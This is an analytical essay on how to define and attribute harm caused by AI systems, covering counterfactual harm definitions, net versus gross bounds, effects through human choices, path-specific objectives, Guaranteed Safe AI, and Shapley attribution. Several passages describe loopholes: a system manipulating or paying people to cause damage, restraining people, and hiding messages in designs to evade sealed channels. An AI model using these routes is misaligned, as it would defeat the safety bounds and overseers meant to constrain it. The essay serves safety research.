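Philosophers disagree about whether harm is counterfactual at all. *The Concept of Harm in Medical Ethics* distinguishes three main accounts, on which people suffer harm if they are worse off than they would otherwise have been, worse off than before, or simply badly off. Richens and colleagues use the first. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, add something close to the third. On their definition, an action harms someone if

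1. the outcome leaves the person below a default level of utility, d; and
2. the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Their causal condition is broader than the but-for test. It is met if the outcome would have been better under an alternative action, with some other facts held as they actually were. The alternative can be anything the agent could have done, whereas Richens and colleagues compare with one default action. If u(o) is the utility of the actual outcome and u(o′) that of the better one, the amount of harm is the largest value of max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)) across the alternatives.

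The default level separates harming people from failing to benefit them. A diner who leaves no tip harms an American waiter, who can expect one, but not a waiter in a country where tipping is unusual. Richens and colleagues can reach the same verdicts by changing the default action.

The causal condition matters more when something else would have done the damage. In one example, a military drone bombs a refugee camp by mistake just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. The simple formula gives zero harm, because the refugees would have died anyway. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the rebels never attacked, so the bombing counts as harm. Richens and colleagues can get the same result with a version of their formula that follows only some causal paths, but the modeller has to choose which ones.

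In another case, a self-driving car detects a stationary vehicle ahead. The car would hit it in 8 seconds, but its standard procedure gives the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence, and Bob suffers a milder injury than the collision would have caused. Compared with doing nothing, steering into the fence benefited him. Beckers and colleagues hold that it still harmed him, because hitting the fence caused an injury, but that it did not "strictly" harm him if the only alternative was worse. If the car could also have alerted Bob, and he would have steered clear, then it did strictly harm him. A manufacturer could therefore reduce the harm attributed to it by leaving safer options out of the causal model.

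The two definitions also disagree about the two treatments. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), a companion paper since expanded, Beckers and colleagues put the harm at 16% for Treatment 1 and 20% for Treatment 2, while the other definition gives 0 and 10%. They count all the deaths from Treatment 2, including those of patients whom the disease would have killed. Treatment 1 leaves 20% of patients to die, and four-fifths of those, or 16% of all patients, would have survived with Treatment 2. They object to using no treatment as the default because a doctor who treats nobody would then harm nobody, so refusing to treat would look better than Treatment 2.

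This objection is weaker against the full decision rule of Richens and colleagues, which also counts the benefit of recovery. With their numbers, Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so no treatment scores higher only if λ is above 3. The objection is correct for a bound on harm alone, because a system can always meet that bound by doing nothing. Being able to do so is mostly an advantage in a safety limit, provided that something else gives the system a reason to be useful.

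Richens and colleagues reply in an appendix to *Counterfactual harm* that the rival definition counts some harmless decisions as harmful. In their example, an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier, whom an enemy sharpshooter then kills. If the officer had tried, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier. The officer could not have saved the soldier, yet the rival definition's broader causal test counts the decision as harm, because it allows holding fixed the fact that the second sharpshooter never fired.

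Measuring harm against a default level can also hide it. If a thief takes money from Bob and a sympathetic colleague replaces it, Bob ends up no worse off than he expected to be, so the theft counts as harmless under the obvious default. A bound on this basis would leave out harm that an AI system caused and other people repaired. For deaths and fires, where the default is plainly to stay alive or not to burn, the simpler measure of Richens and colleagues seems easier to apply, except perhaps when several causes could each have produced the same outcome.

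### Trading one death for another rescue

If harm prevented cancels harm caused, a system is allowed to kill some people as long as it saves enough others. Beckers and colleagues use a standard example in which a hospital kidnaps Billy, a healthy passer-by, and takes his organs to save five patients. Subtracting the five lives saved from the one death gives −4 net deaths. A gross count includes only the harm caused. If everyone's current state of health is the default, taking the organs harms Billy, while leaving him alone harms nobody.

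A net bound also permits larger catastrophes from systems that do more good, even though it is meant to prevent catastrophes. Suppose a medical AI saves 2,000 lives in a normal year, and the regulator caps net attributable deaths at 1,000. If a faulty update makes it kill 2,500 patients in a year when it still saves 2,000, net deaths are 500 and the system complies. It could kill up to 3,000 patients that year without exceeding the cap.

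Crediting the system for harm prevented also creates the same incentive to interfere as a raw cap, since every death it prevented would lower its net total and leave more room under the limit. A gross bound counts only harm caused, so doing nothing scores zero and no action can score lower.

Offsetting harm with benefit is easier to accept when both fall on the same person. Most patients would accept a sore arm in exchange for protection from a disease, but Billy gets nothing in exchange for his organs. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) counts a companion system as harmful if it leaves someone worse off overall than they would have been without it or with a more responsibly designed one. The paper does not attempt to weigh substantial harm to some people against benefits to others.

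### Vaccines, safer cars and Russian roulette

A gross limit can forbid things that almost everyone would want. If a vaccine designed by an AI system saved 50,000 people and killed 200 others through rare reactions, it would breach a gross limit of 100 deaths. If self-driving cars cut a country's road deaths from 10,000 a year to 5,000, the crashes would mostly happen at different times and places than they would have with human drivers, so nearly all of the 5,000 victims would be people who would otherwise have lived. Raising the limit to allow for this would also allow a disaster that killed thousands.

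Beckers and colleagues consider a related case, in which driving at 80% of the speed limit cuts the chance of a fatal accident from one in a million per trip to one in two million, yet most people want cars that drive at the limit. Adding up expected harm favours the slower cars. Beckers and colleagues can reproduce the popular preference by giving very small probabilities a weight of zero. That may describe how people think about driving, but it would defeat the purpose of a physical outcome bound, which is to limit very small probabilities of very large harms.

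*Russian roulette* (Gelman and Mikhaeil, 2024) gives a simpler objection to counting harm more heavily than benefit. A player must choose between firing a six-chamber and a seven-chamber gun, each with one bullet. The seven-chamber gun is obviously better. But if the two spins are independent, then in 5 cases out of 42 switching to it kills a player who would have lived, and in 6 out of 42 it saves one who would have died. If a life saved counts half as much as a life taken, the switch scores 3/42 − 5/42 = −1/21, so a player following this rule would choose the more dangerous gun.

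Their solution is to average over the luck first and then compare each person's chance of survival. Everyone's chance rises from 5/6 to 6/7, so the switch harms nobody. They contrast this with two snakebite antidotes. One fails in the sixth of patients who have a certain gene, and the other fails in the seventh who have a different gene. The total deaths are the same as before, but switching antidotes now takes protection away from particular people, so it makes more sense to give their deaths extra weight. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) also rejects the assumption that every individual outcome is fixed in advance, and extends the standard causal models to allow for chance.

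Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, defend giving extra weight to harm caused. They apply the numbers from the roulette example to a bail hearing, where about 86% of defendants avoid rearrest if the judge imposes cash bail and 83% if the judge releases them. Bail prevents rearrest for 14% of defendants but leads to it for 12% who would otherwise have avoided it. A judge might reasonably choose release, because harm the state causes seems worse than harm it fails to prevent. Koch and colleagues also prove that such preferences satisfy the usual axioms of rational choice if the preferences are defined over what would happen under every option, instead of only over what does happen. They add that averaging first, as Gelman and Mikhaeil propose, generally removes the extra weight on harm that it was supposed to preserve.

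The proof shows that a gross rule can be consistent, but not that it is a good rule. Someone can believe that an AI system shouldn't harvest Billy's organs without preferring the six-chamber gun.

### Ranking in circles and measuring the overlap

*Counterfactual harm: a counter-argument* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2026) uses an invented example with three ways of handling latent tuberculosis to show that minimising the number of people harmed can rank options in a circle.

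| Option | Results |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die, 5/6 keep latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively resistant tuberculosis, 1/2 recover with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multiple-drug-resistant tuberculosis, 1/6 recover without side effects |

Strong antibiotics harm at most half of patients compared with no treatment, and weak antibiotics harm at most half compared with strong ones. A rule that benefit must be at least as common as harm would therefore allow a switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then from strong to weak. But weak antibiotics harm at least two-thirds of patients compared with no treatment. Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing average utility instead, which lets benefits to some patients offset harms to others.

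This circle is a good reason not to judge each new version of a system only against the previous one, but it is a weaker objection to gross bounds on deaths or fires. It depends on counting small and large harms equally, and Sawant and Stensrud note that it disappears when there are only two possible outcomes and harm and benefit have equal weight. It also depends on changing the baseline between comparisons. With one fixed baseline, each option gets a single harm score, so the options can be ranked without a circle.

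Measurement is a bigger problem. A trial of the two battery designs could show that one has 15 fires and the other 20, but not how many sites would burn whichever design they used, so gross harm could be anywhere from 0 to 15. Sawant and Stensrud point out that narrowing such ranges usually takes assumptions that no experiment can test. A gross count depends on how the two designs' results overlap, and Koch and colleagues report that trials can determine the expected value of a counterfactual utility only if it depends on each option's results separately.

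Counting increases in risk for groups of sites avoids much of this difficulty, because a trial can measure each group's fire rate. Suppose the older design's 20 fires would be spread evenly over the 10,000 sites, while all 15 of the AI design's fires happen at 1,000 damp coastal sites. Expected fires rise from 2 to 15 on the coast and fall from 18 to 0 inland. If the AI design gets no credit for the fires prevented inland, it is responsible for 13 fires. If its fires were also spread evenly, every site would be safer and it would be responsible for none.

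The result still depends on how the sites are grouped. A developer that reported all 10,000 sites as one group would get zero even if the coast had become much more dangerous. Dividing the sites until each one's outcome was certain would restore the full 15. A regulator would therefore have to set the groups before seeing the results. Beckers and colleagues similarly require groups to be named in advance for their own remedy, which sums individual harms and adds a penalty when one of those groups suffers much more than average.

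## Effects that pass through later human choices

The AI system's battery design leads to 75 fires over ten years, and 40 of them would not have happened if the operator had continued inspections after year 5. The operator chose to stop inspecting, so it is unclear whether to attribute those 40 fires to the AI system.

The problem is worse for a system that can only write, because its designs and scientific papers change the physical world only when somebody reads them and acts on them. If a human decision ends the system's responsibility, almost nothing is attributable to it, and it could hand out recipes for nerve gas and still meet any bound on physical outcomes. But if human decisions don't affect its responsibility, the system may be responsible for everything people do with its science. Suppose it publishes a cheaper way to make ammonia. Farmers use the ammonia for fertiliser, other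 people use it for bombs, and 30 years later a chemist builds on the paper to make a new poison. A plain but-for test attributes all the resulting deaths to the system.

If a system shares harmless experimental results and people later use them to build something dangerous, most of the responsibility seems to lie with those people. If the system persuaded them to build it, most of the responsibility no longer seems to be theirs. Courts and ordinary people have similar difficulty assigning blame when another person's choice comes between an act and the harm.

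### Counting people's reactions

A comparison with inaction includes human reactions by default, because anything people do only if the system produces its output is part of the difference. This can lead to strange results. If a medical AI saves a patient who later causes a fatal crash, the victim's death counts against the AI. If an AI deflected an asteroid that would have killed everyone, every later murder would count against it.

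Such a rule gives the system an incentive to restrain people, a problem that researchers call clinginess. The battery designer could reduce the fires attributed to it by binding the operator to a strict inspection contract, or by preventing anyone from adapting the design for a new purpose. The agent that takes a customer's sushi off the belt has a similar incentive. Changing the baseline from the starting state to inaction removes that incentive in the sushi case, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, but not in the battery case, because people react to the design only because the system produced it.

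One reply is that restraining people is a large change to the world, so a rule that penalises change should discourage it. The system might then avoid influencing people more than it has to. This is a reasonable defence of a penalty on every kind of change, although nobody has a good measure of how much a system restrains people. The reply is much weaker for a bound on physical outcomes, because a contract can restrain people without physically damaging anything.

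The stepwise inaction baseline limits the problem to the time before the system acts. Once the design is published, people's reactions to it are part of the baseline, so the system gains nothing by restraining them. Before publication, the forecast of what would follow still includes those reactions, so the system prefers outputs that people will react to less. This preference can be good, such as when the system chooses a battery that tolerates neglect, but it can also lead the system to arrange in advance that nobody can react at all.

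### Leaving people's reactions out

A simple game shows how a rule could exclude human reactions, and what goes wrong when it does. A human H and a machine M each choose an action at every turn. This is a stochastic game ⟨I, S, A, P, g⟩, where I is the set of players, S is the set of possible states of the world, A is the actions open to each player (always including doing nothing), P is the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and g is the payoffs. H follows a policy π_H and M follows π_M, and effects(π_H, π_M) is the set of everything that results, immediately or later.

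The ordinary comparison with inaction, written ∅, is

effects(π_H, π_M) − effects(π_H, ∅)

This includes H's reactions, since H may behave differently when M does nothing. To remove them, the rule can make H behave in both worlds as if M had acted:

effects(π_H, π_M) − effects(π_H | π_M, ∅)

Here π_H | π_M is what H does after seeing M follow its policy. If M's behavior leads H to press a button, H now presses it in both worlds, so the effects of pressing it cancel out.

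This rule works only if M's actions don't change what H can do. Suppose M pushes a vase to the left, to a spot where H can now break it, and H decides to do so. In the comparison world M never pushed the vase, so H's attempt fails and the vase survives. Under the rule, the broken vase then counts against M, although breaking it was H's decision. The battery example has the same structure, because the operator could not have neglected the batteries if nobody had installed them.

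A better version applies the stepwise inaction baseline at every turn. By the time H breaks the vase, M's push has happened in both the actual world and the baseline, so M is responsible for the push and H for the breakage. The rule also has to ignore effects that never occur. For example, if M plans to push a vase off a table and catch it, stopping halfway would break the vase, but completing the plan would not. This approach assumes that the designers can list every agent in the environment and that M can predict each of them perfectly.

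Even with those assumptions, M can avoid the rule by getting H to do the damage. It might threaten H with a large loss, or manipulate H more directly. This is a serious loophole in a physical outcome bound, because persuading, tricking or paying somebody is often the easiest way to get something done.

Counting human reactions gives the system a reason to restrain people, but excluding those reactions is safe only if people can't be corrupted. Using inaction from the start as the baseline removes the system's reason to work through people but can lead to offsetting, while a stepwise baseline avoids offsetting but leaves that reason in place.

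Avoiding the trade-off would require a rule that distinguishes H breaking the vase at gunpoint from H breaking it for their own reasons after M did something innocent. In both cases M acts, H reacts and the vase breaks, so a list of effects won't distinguish them. The cases differ in how M's action influenced H.

### Counting only some causal routes

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to damage by deliberate action. A person's political beliefs are an example. Designers would struggle to write down which beliefs a recommender system should encourage, and a system that tried to change them could do a lot of harm. In the paper's approach, designers exclude causal routes through beliefs from the system's objective, so that it has no reason to influence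 beliefs, rather than trying to reward the right ones.

The method starts from a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which variables affect which others. One node is the agent's decision, another is its utility, and the rest describe the world. The agent may have a reason to control a variable X only if arrows lead from the decision through X to the utility, because otherwise it gains nothing by controlling X.

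To remove unwanted routes, Farquhar and colleagues use an idea that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 2001, the path-specific effect. This is the effect that a change has when it travels along chosen arrows only, while everything on the other routes stays as it would have been without the change. Let a be the action under consideration, ā a default action, and Z the delicate variables. The agent's score for a is

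U(a, Z_ā)

where Z_ā is the value that Z would have had under the default action. In other words, the agent plans as if its choice had no effect on the delicate variables.

In the paper's simplest example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the agent can push that person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and collects 10. An agent with the path-specific score evaluates the short way as if the person were still blocking it, which would give no reward, so it goes the long way.

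The path-specific agent still responds to changes it didn't plan. When Farquhar and colleagues made it act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident and then took the shorter route. They regard this as acceptable in many cases, since the person is already in the river. The result also shows that the method concerns motives, because it removes the agent's reason to push somebody in without counting the drowning itself.

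A second test used a simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. The simulation assumes that users become more interested in whatever they see, so a recommender can get more clicks by making their tastes more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues trained recommenders to ignore clicks gained in this way, and tried three methods of estimating what users' tastes would otherwise have been. Over 100 runs, all three slowed the drift in tastes with no meaningful loss of accuracy. But tastes still drifted, and some drift occurred even when the recommendations were random. Removing a system's incentive to change something makes that thing safe only if the system's behaviour without the incentive does little harm to it. Farquhar and colleagues call this property stability and say it seems hard to prove.

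A system may also influence a delicate variable systematically without any incentive to do so. For example, the articles a user finds most interesting might also radicalise that user. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) has a broader concept for such cases, the "impact incentive", which covers both predictable side effects and effects that the agent uses as means.

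A later paper, *MONA* (2025), applies the same graphical test to future effects. It trains an agent on its immediate reward plus a separate approval reward at each step. It proves that, when choosing an action, the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent has an incentive to control all of them. An agent trained this way would have no reason to change how people behave next year, for example. It does have a reason to influence the approval it gets now, and if a person gives that approval, it could do so by influencing that person's judgment.

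All these methods change what the system tries to achieve. A reward that ignores whatever the system gains through people's decisions gives it no reason to manipulate anyone. Ignoring such effects in a count of harm has the opposite effect, because damage the system does by manipulating people would not count. A sensible design would probably exclude effects that pass through human decisions from the reward but include them in the bound on harm.

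A system that gets no credit for changing the battery operator's behaviour has no reason to send the operator a warning, since a warning also works through a human decision. Its designers would have to explicitly allow certain influences, such as accurate safety notices.

### The battery fires divided by route

With inspections kept up, the AI design has 35 fires over ten years, 5 fewer than the older design's 40. The decision to skip inspections adds 40 fires. The AI design's total effect, including the part that passes through that decision, is therefore 35 more fires than the older design.

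Under the formal definition, whether a rule excluding human decisions would attribute −5 fires to the system depends on what the operator would have done with the older design. The path-specific effect combines the AI design with the inspections that would have taken place without it. The table compares two reasons why the operator might have stopped inspecting.

| Why inspections stop after year 5 | With the older design, the operator would have | Effect of the design apart from any change in inspections | Effect through the change in inspections |
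|---|---|---|---|
| The AI system's manual wrongly calls them unnecessary | kept inspecting | −5 | +40 |
| The operator saves money on every battery it owns | stopped as well | +35 | 0 |

If the operator was always going to stop, the output didn't cause that decision, so no causal route from the output runs through it. The design performs badly when operators cut costs. A rule that excludes human routes therefore attributes 35 fires to the system when the operator decides independently to cut costs, but credits it with preventing 5 when its own manual misled the operator.

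That result is nearly the reverse of what it should be. Attributing the 35 fires in the thrifty case is defensible, because a designer can expect some owners to neglect maintenance and the older design tolerated it. But excusing the false manual makes little sense under any theory of responsibility.

A third kind of operator is harder to classify. Suppose each inspection of the AI-designed batteries takes twice as long, the manual is accurate about this, and the operator stops inspecting because of the expense. The design then caused the decision without misleading anyone. A rule that counts only effects produced by deception would exclude the resulting fires, while a rule that counts every change in behaviour a designer could reasonably have expected would include them. A regulator who mainly wants fewer fires would probably prefer the broader rule.

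A bound limited to intended harm would miss most accidents. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome helps it achieve utility, which requires a causal path from its decision through the outcome to its utility. If the developer rewarded the battery designer for low running costs, the system might intend the skipped inspections, because they save money. It wouldn't intend the fires, because they don't increase its reward, so the bound would miss all of them.

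Path-specific effects are also hard to measure in practice. A trial can compare operators who have the AI design with operators who have the older one, but it can't include an operator who has the AI design and behaves as if they had the older one. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone can't identify the path-specific effects they use, except for effects of a single time step. A simulator can supply them, given further assumptions.

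When the whole alternative can't be simulated, their paper suggests cruder estimates, such as holding the delicate variable at its starting value. For the batteries, that means assuming inspections continue as in year 1. Both rows of the table would then show a direct effect of −5, with no difference between the misled operator and the thrifty one.

### Allowing for every choice people might make

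A bound can avoid predicting human decisions by covering all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling human behaviour as nondeterminism, which means that the world model lists possible behaviours without giving each one a probability. The verifier must then show that the system meets its specification for every behaviour on the list. If K is the set of behaviours, the bound becomes

P_k(attributable harm within T exceeds B) ≤ ε for every k in K

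The verifier only needs to know what would happen if the operator skips inspections and what would happen if the operator does them. It no longer has to predict which the operator will choose. This is a big practical advantage, because an accurate model of human behaviour would be about as complicated as a human.

Dalrymple's own outline, *A list of core AI safety problems*, uses the same idea to try to stop a system from controlling people. He proposes penalising a system for making the world diverge from a status quo in which no powerful AI acts. He recognises that this gives the system a reason to hold things to the expected course, which is also interference. His remedy is to make the model deeply uncertain about human decisions, so that, he says, leaving people alone becomes the most effective way to limit the largest possible divergence. A commenter asked how to define divergence so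 that the system leaves people alone but can still do useful work, since anything it does will have butterfly effects. The outline doesn't define it, so this part of the proposal is hard to assess.

If K contains everything people could physically do, almost no output is acceptable, because somebody could attack a battery with an axe or use nearly any result in chemistry to hurt people. The system might still be able to do a few jobs, such as installing solar panels with robots that speak to people only from a fixed script, but it could not write papers.

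Engineers of self-driving cars have already faced this problem. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) point out that when a car is surrounded by others on a motorway, nothing it does can guarantee that it avoids a crash. It could avoid every such situation only by staying off the road. Human drivers manage by making reasonable assumptions about the worst that others will do, and Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues quantify these assumptions.

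The basic case is one car following another. The rear car needs a gap of at least

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρa)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2c)

or zero if this is negative. The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate by up to a while it is responding and then brakes by at least b. The front car brakes by at most c, which is an assumption about somebody else's behaviour. To take an invented case, let both cars travel at 30 metres per second, with ρ = 1 second, a = 2, b = 4 and c = 8 metres per second squared. The gap is then about 103 metres. If the front car might stop instantly, as if it had hit a wall, c is infinite and the gap grows to 159 metres.

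A larger c makes the guarantee hold in more situations but makes the car so cautious that it disrupts traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulation to set such values. Once they are set, the model can also be used to assign responsibility. If both drivers respond properly to a dangerous situation and neither exceeds the assumed limits, they don't collide. A driver who fails to respond properly is responsible for the crash. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the approach, also states that no car can ensure future safety without assumptions about other vehicles.

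The engineering body IEEE has since published a standard, 2846-2022, which sets out a minimum set of assumptions about what other road users may reasonably do. IEEE's slide deck *Overview of P2846* (2022) raises the question of whether a driver should expect a pedestrian to jump sideways into the road at any moment, or only what experience makes reasonably foreseeable. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) used the standard's method to express assumptions about road users as numerical limits on their motion. IEEE's working group has completed an amendment, 2846a-2025, and warns that the standard doesn't guarantee the overall system's safety in all scenarios.

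A regulator could write a similar list for batteries. It might require designers to allow for operators who stop inspecting after a few years and installers who ignore the spacing rules, but not for arsonists. The worst case for the AI design is +35 fires if the list includes skipped inspections and −5 if it doesn't, in which case any further fires are the operator's responsibility. Such a list is probably the most practical approach because it settles in advance which human choices the designer has to plan for.

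When the verifier compares the actual world with one without the AI, it is better to hold fixed how the operator responds to information. An operator who believes manuals then skips inspections only in the world where the manual recommends skipping them. If the verifier instead uses the same operator actions in both worlds, a misleading manual makes no difference, because the operator skips inspections in both. If it lets the actions vary freely, it may compare a reckless operator who has the AI design with a careful one who has the older design, and count the difference against the AI.

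Roads are also an easy case because drivers follow traffic laws, engineers have observed them for a long time, and the dangerous part of an encounter lasts seconds. Nobody has a comparable record of what people do with a new scientific result. People may also change their behaviour in response to the system. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that people might drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them, which would undermine a safety estimate based on earlier driving.

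If hundreds of operators buy the batteries, a model may predict fairly well how many will neglect them, even if it cannot predict what any one operator will do. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that the framework is less suited to problems that depend on the actions of individual people and where averaging over many people does not help. It also says the approach is not promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety.

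### Telling persuasion from information

The problem is hardest for chatbots, because their outputs mainly affect what people believe. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on so many facts about the person and the world that the rule needs an extremely detailed world model. They also consider forbidding only advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but checking compliance would require a reliable way to read an opaque system's beliefs.

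Some influence on beliefs is clearly desirable, such as a doctor's warning to a smoker or a good argument in a scientific paper. A usable path rule would have to count harm that results from manipulation without counting every consequence of informing someone.

A reader commenting on Dalrymple's list doubts that this is possible without settling what people ought to value. The reader's example is a catastrophe in which AI-made propaganda leaves everyone effectively insane. To detect it, a checker would have to recognise when an argument is leading people towards something wrong by their real values or by correct philosophical reasoning, and nobody can write down either standard.

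One test tries to distinguish information from manipulation without value judgements by looking at how people's decisions depend on their goals. Information helps people with different goals make different choices, whereas manipulation leads them all to the same choice regardless of their goals. An accurate manual would lead a cautious operator to inspect the batteries and a reckless one to skip the inspection. A manual that wrongly calls inspection pointless would lead both to skip it. The test requires knowledge of people's goals, and a capable system would also look for any form of manipulation that the definition had missed.

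Farquhar and colleagues have a partial answer, because removing the incentive to influence beliefs doesn't require ranking beliefs from good to bad. But someone still has to decide which parts of the world are delicate, which they call a complicated ethical decision and which has large consequences. In their recommender test, they treated users' tastes as delicate but not their loyalty to the service, on the view that a system may fairly earn loyalty by being useful, though a critic of addictive apps might well disagree.

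The problem is often more manageable for physical outcomes than these examples suggest. A regulator can check the battery manual's claim about fires against fire records without a theory of human values. The rule could count any harm that results from a decision the operator wouldn't have made with accurate information. This covers an operator who was misled, but not one who knew the risk and accepted it. It doesn't deal with selective emphasis or threats, and it doesn't help with political or moral persuasion, where there may be no accurate figure to compare with.

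### Restricting systems to structured channels

Dalrymple responds to the commenter by proposing to keep powerful systems away from open conversation. Under his plan, the most capable system stays in a sealed environment and submits only a proposed controller and an argument that the controller meets a formal specification. That argument contains no claims about what people ought to want. People discuss what they ought to want earlier, while writing the specification, with help only from AI systems that aren't smarter than humans.

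He also acknowledges that somebody could abuse this arrangement by replacing the deliberately vague model of human behaviour with a detailed model of how the nervous system responds to language. The sealed system would still make only factual arguments, but the controller it produced might well use persuasion once people deployed it.

Critics reply that a structured channel only makes manipulation indirect. A malicious system could hide messages in details of an engineering drawing that don't affect the design's performance, or influence people by what it leaves out. Penalising complicated designs might remove some hidden messages, but a very capable system may be able to manipulate people without adding much complexity.

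*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a stronger defense against hidden messages. The verifier can require a proof that no other solution meets the specification. The system can then only give that solution or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information. If uniqueness is too hard to prove, the verifier can limit the system's freedom to choose among solutions. A choice among 1,024 equally acceptable battery designs, for example, can carry up to 10 bits, which is too little for a persuasive message.

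Work on this idea has continued since Dalrymple left ARIA. The introduction to the *Cognitive Revolution* podcast episode *Alignment with Awakening* describes problems specified so tightly, with 50 tiebreakers, that a sealed system can hide nothing in its answers. It reports his estimate that 5 to 12% of GDP could eventually rely on provably unique solutions. Even if he is right, such solutions would not cover most current uses of AI, including nearly all advice and most scientific writing.

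Uniqueness also doesn't prevent the ordinary consequences of an honest answer. The only battery design that meets the specification may still need inspections, which the operator may skip. The specification can address this by requiring the design to stay within the fire limit even if inspections stop after year 5. A verifier can check that from the battery's physics, without modeling what the operator believes.

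## Outcomes that several systems produce together

Suppose the battery operator stopped inspections on the advice of a second AI system, which it uses to cut costs. Stopping them would have been harmless with the older design, and the AI design would have been safer than the older one if inspections had continued, so it is hard to say how many of the extra fires to attribute to each system.

### How the but-for test fails

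In a simple invented example, a river can absorb 10 units of a pollutant a day, and its fish die if it receives more. Three AI systems each run a factory on the bank.

Suppose three factories, each run by a different AI system, release waste into a river, and 12 units kill the fish but 8 do not. If each factory releases 4 units, the river receives 12 and the fish die. Without any one factory's waste, the total would have been 8, so each system is a but-for cause of the deaths. If each factory releases 6 units, the river receives 18. Removing any one factory's waste still leaves 12, which is enough to kill the fish, so no system is a but-for cause even though each factory releases 50% more than in the first case.

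Philosophers and lawyers call the 6-unit case overdetermination, because there are more causes than the outcome needs. It creates a serious loophole in a physical outcome bound. A verifier that checked each system separately, with the other two running as usual, would reject all three at 4 units but approve them at 6, so systems that coordinated could comply by polluting more. Measuring marginal risk has the same flaw when two companies release equally dangerous models.

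The but-for test fails because it removes one system at a time. If all three factories release nothing, the fish live, so the group is a but-for cause in both cases. It is harder to attribute the outcome to individual members of the group.

### Belonging to a sufficient set

One repair is to ask whether a contribution was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the outcome. This is called the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". According to *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré first described it, and the legal scholar Wright developed it in much more detail.

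At 6 units each, any two factories are enough to kill the fish, but one alone is not, so each factory is a necessary member of a sufficient pair. At 4 units each, it takes all three to kill the fish, so each is a necessary member of the full set. Under the NESS test, all three factories are therefore causes in both cases, which is the result most people would want.

The NESS test works well here because arithmetic determines which sets are sufficient. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* objects that the test as usually stated doesn't define "sufficient". For a battery fire, it is unclear whether a sufficient set must include the oxygen in the air or the absence of a sprinkler. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) supplies a definition for cases that already have a causal model. It also treats a cause of a cause as a cause. Attributing harm to AI outputs requires some rule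 like this, since they rarely cause harm directly, but the rule also makes a paper on ammonia a cause of every later death from work that builds on it.

The test can also miss a real contributor. Suppose one factory releases 12 units and another releases 6. Every sufficient set contains the 12, which is enough by itself, so the 6 is never necessary and doesn't count as a cause. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) discusses a similar case, in which Jane and Julie both give Bob a dose and he dies, but Jane's dose isn't necessary for any sufficient set. The paper calls it strange that the verdict depends on how many alternative actions the model allows Julie. The verdict on the river changes in a similar way if an analyst treats the 12 units as 12 separate releases, because 5 of them plus the other factory's 6 make a sufficient set that needs the 6.

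### Dividing the outcome with the Shapley value

The NESS test gives only a yes-or-no result, but a bound requires an amount. The usual way to calculate one is the Shapley value, from economics. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) explains that it was originally meant to divide a financial surplus fairly among the producers who jointly created it.

Imagine the systems joining one at a time, in every possible order. Each time, write down how much worse the outcome gets when a given system joins. That system's Shapley value is the average over all the orders. In symbols, with n systems in the set N and v(S) the harm when only the systems in S are active, system i gets

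φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of systems in S.

Let v be 1 if the river receives more than 10 units and 0 otherwise. If each factory releases 4 units, the third to join causes the breach. Each factory is third in 2 of the 6 possible orders, so each gets 1/3. If each releases 6 units, the second to join causes the breach. Each factory is second in 2 of the 6 orders, so each again gets 1/3.

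Alternatively, v can be the number of units above the limit. At 4 units each, only the third factory to join adds to the excess, by 2 units, so each factory's average is 2/3 of a unit. At 6 units each, the first factory to join adds nothing, the second adds 2 and the third adds 6, so each factory's average is 8/3, or about 2.67 units. The table adds two cases with unequal releases.

| Units released | But-for causes | NESS causes | Shapley share of the breach | Shapley share of the excess |
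|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | all three | all three | 1/3 each | 0.67 each |
| 6, 6, 6 | none | all three | 1/3 each | 2.67 each |
| 9, 9, 2 | none | all three | 1/3 each | 4.5, 4.5, 1 |
| 12, 6 | only the 12 | only the 12 | 1, 0 | 5, 3 |

Dividing the excess gives more sensible answers than dividing the breach. A factory that releases 2 units shouldn't bear the same responsibility as one that releases 9, and a factory that releases 6 units beside one that releases 12 still makes the river worse. Dividing the breach is appropriate only if the damage is all or nothing.

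Several research groups have used the formula this way. *Who is Responsible?* (2024) applies it to safety violations by groups of machines and rescales the results so that the "degrees of responsibility" add to 1. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends it to systems that involve chance. It points out that an agent that contributes nothing gets a share of zero, and that shares from two independent situations can be added together.

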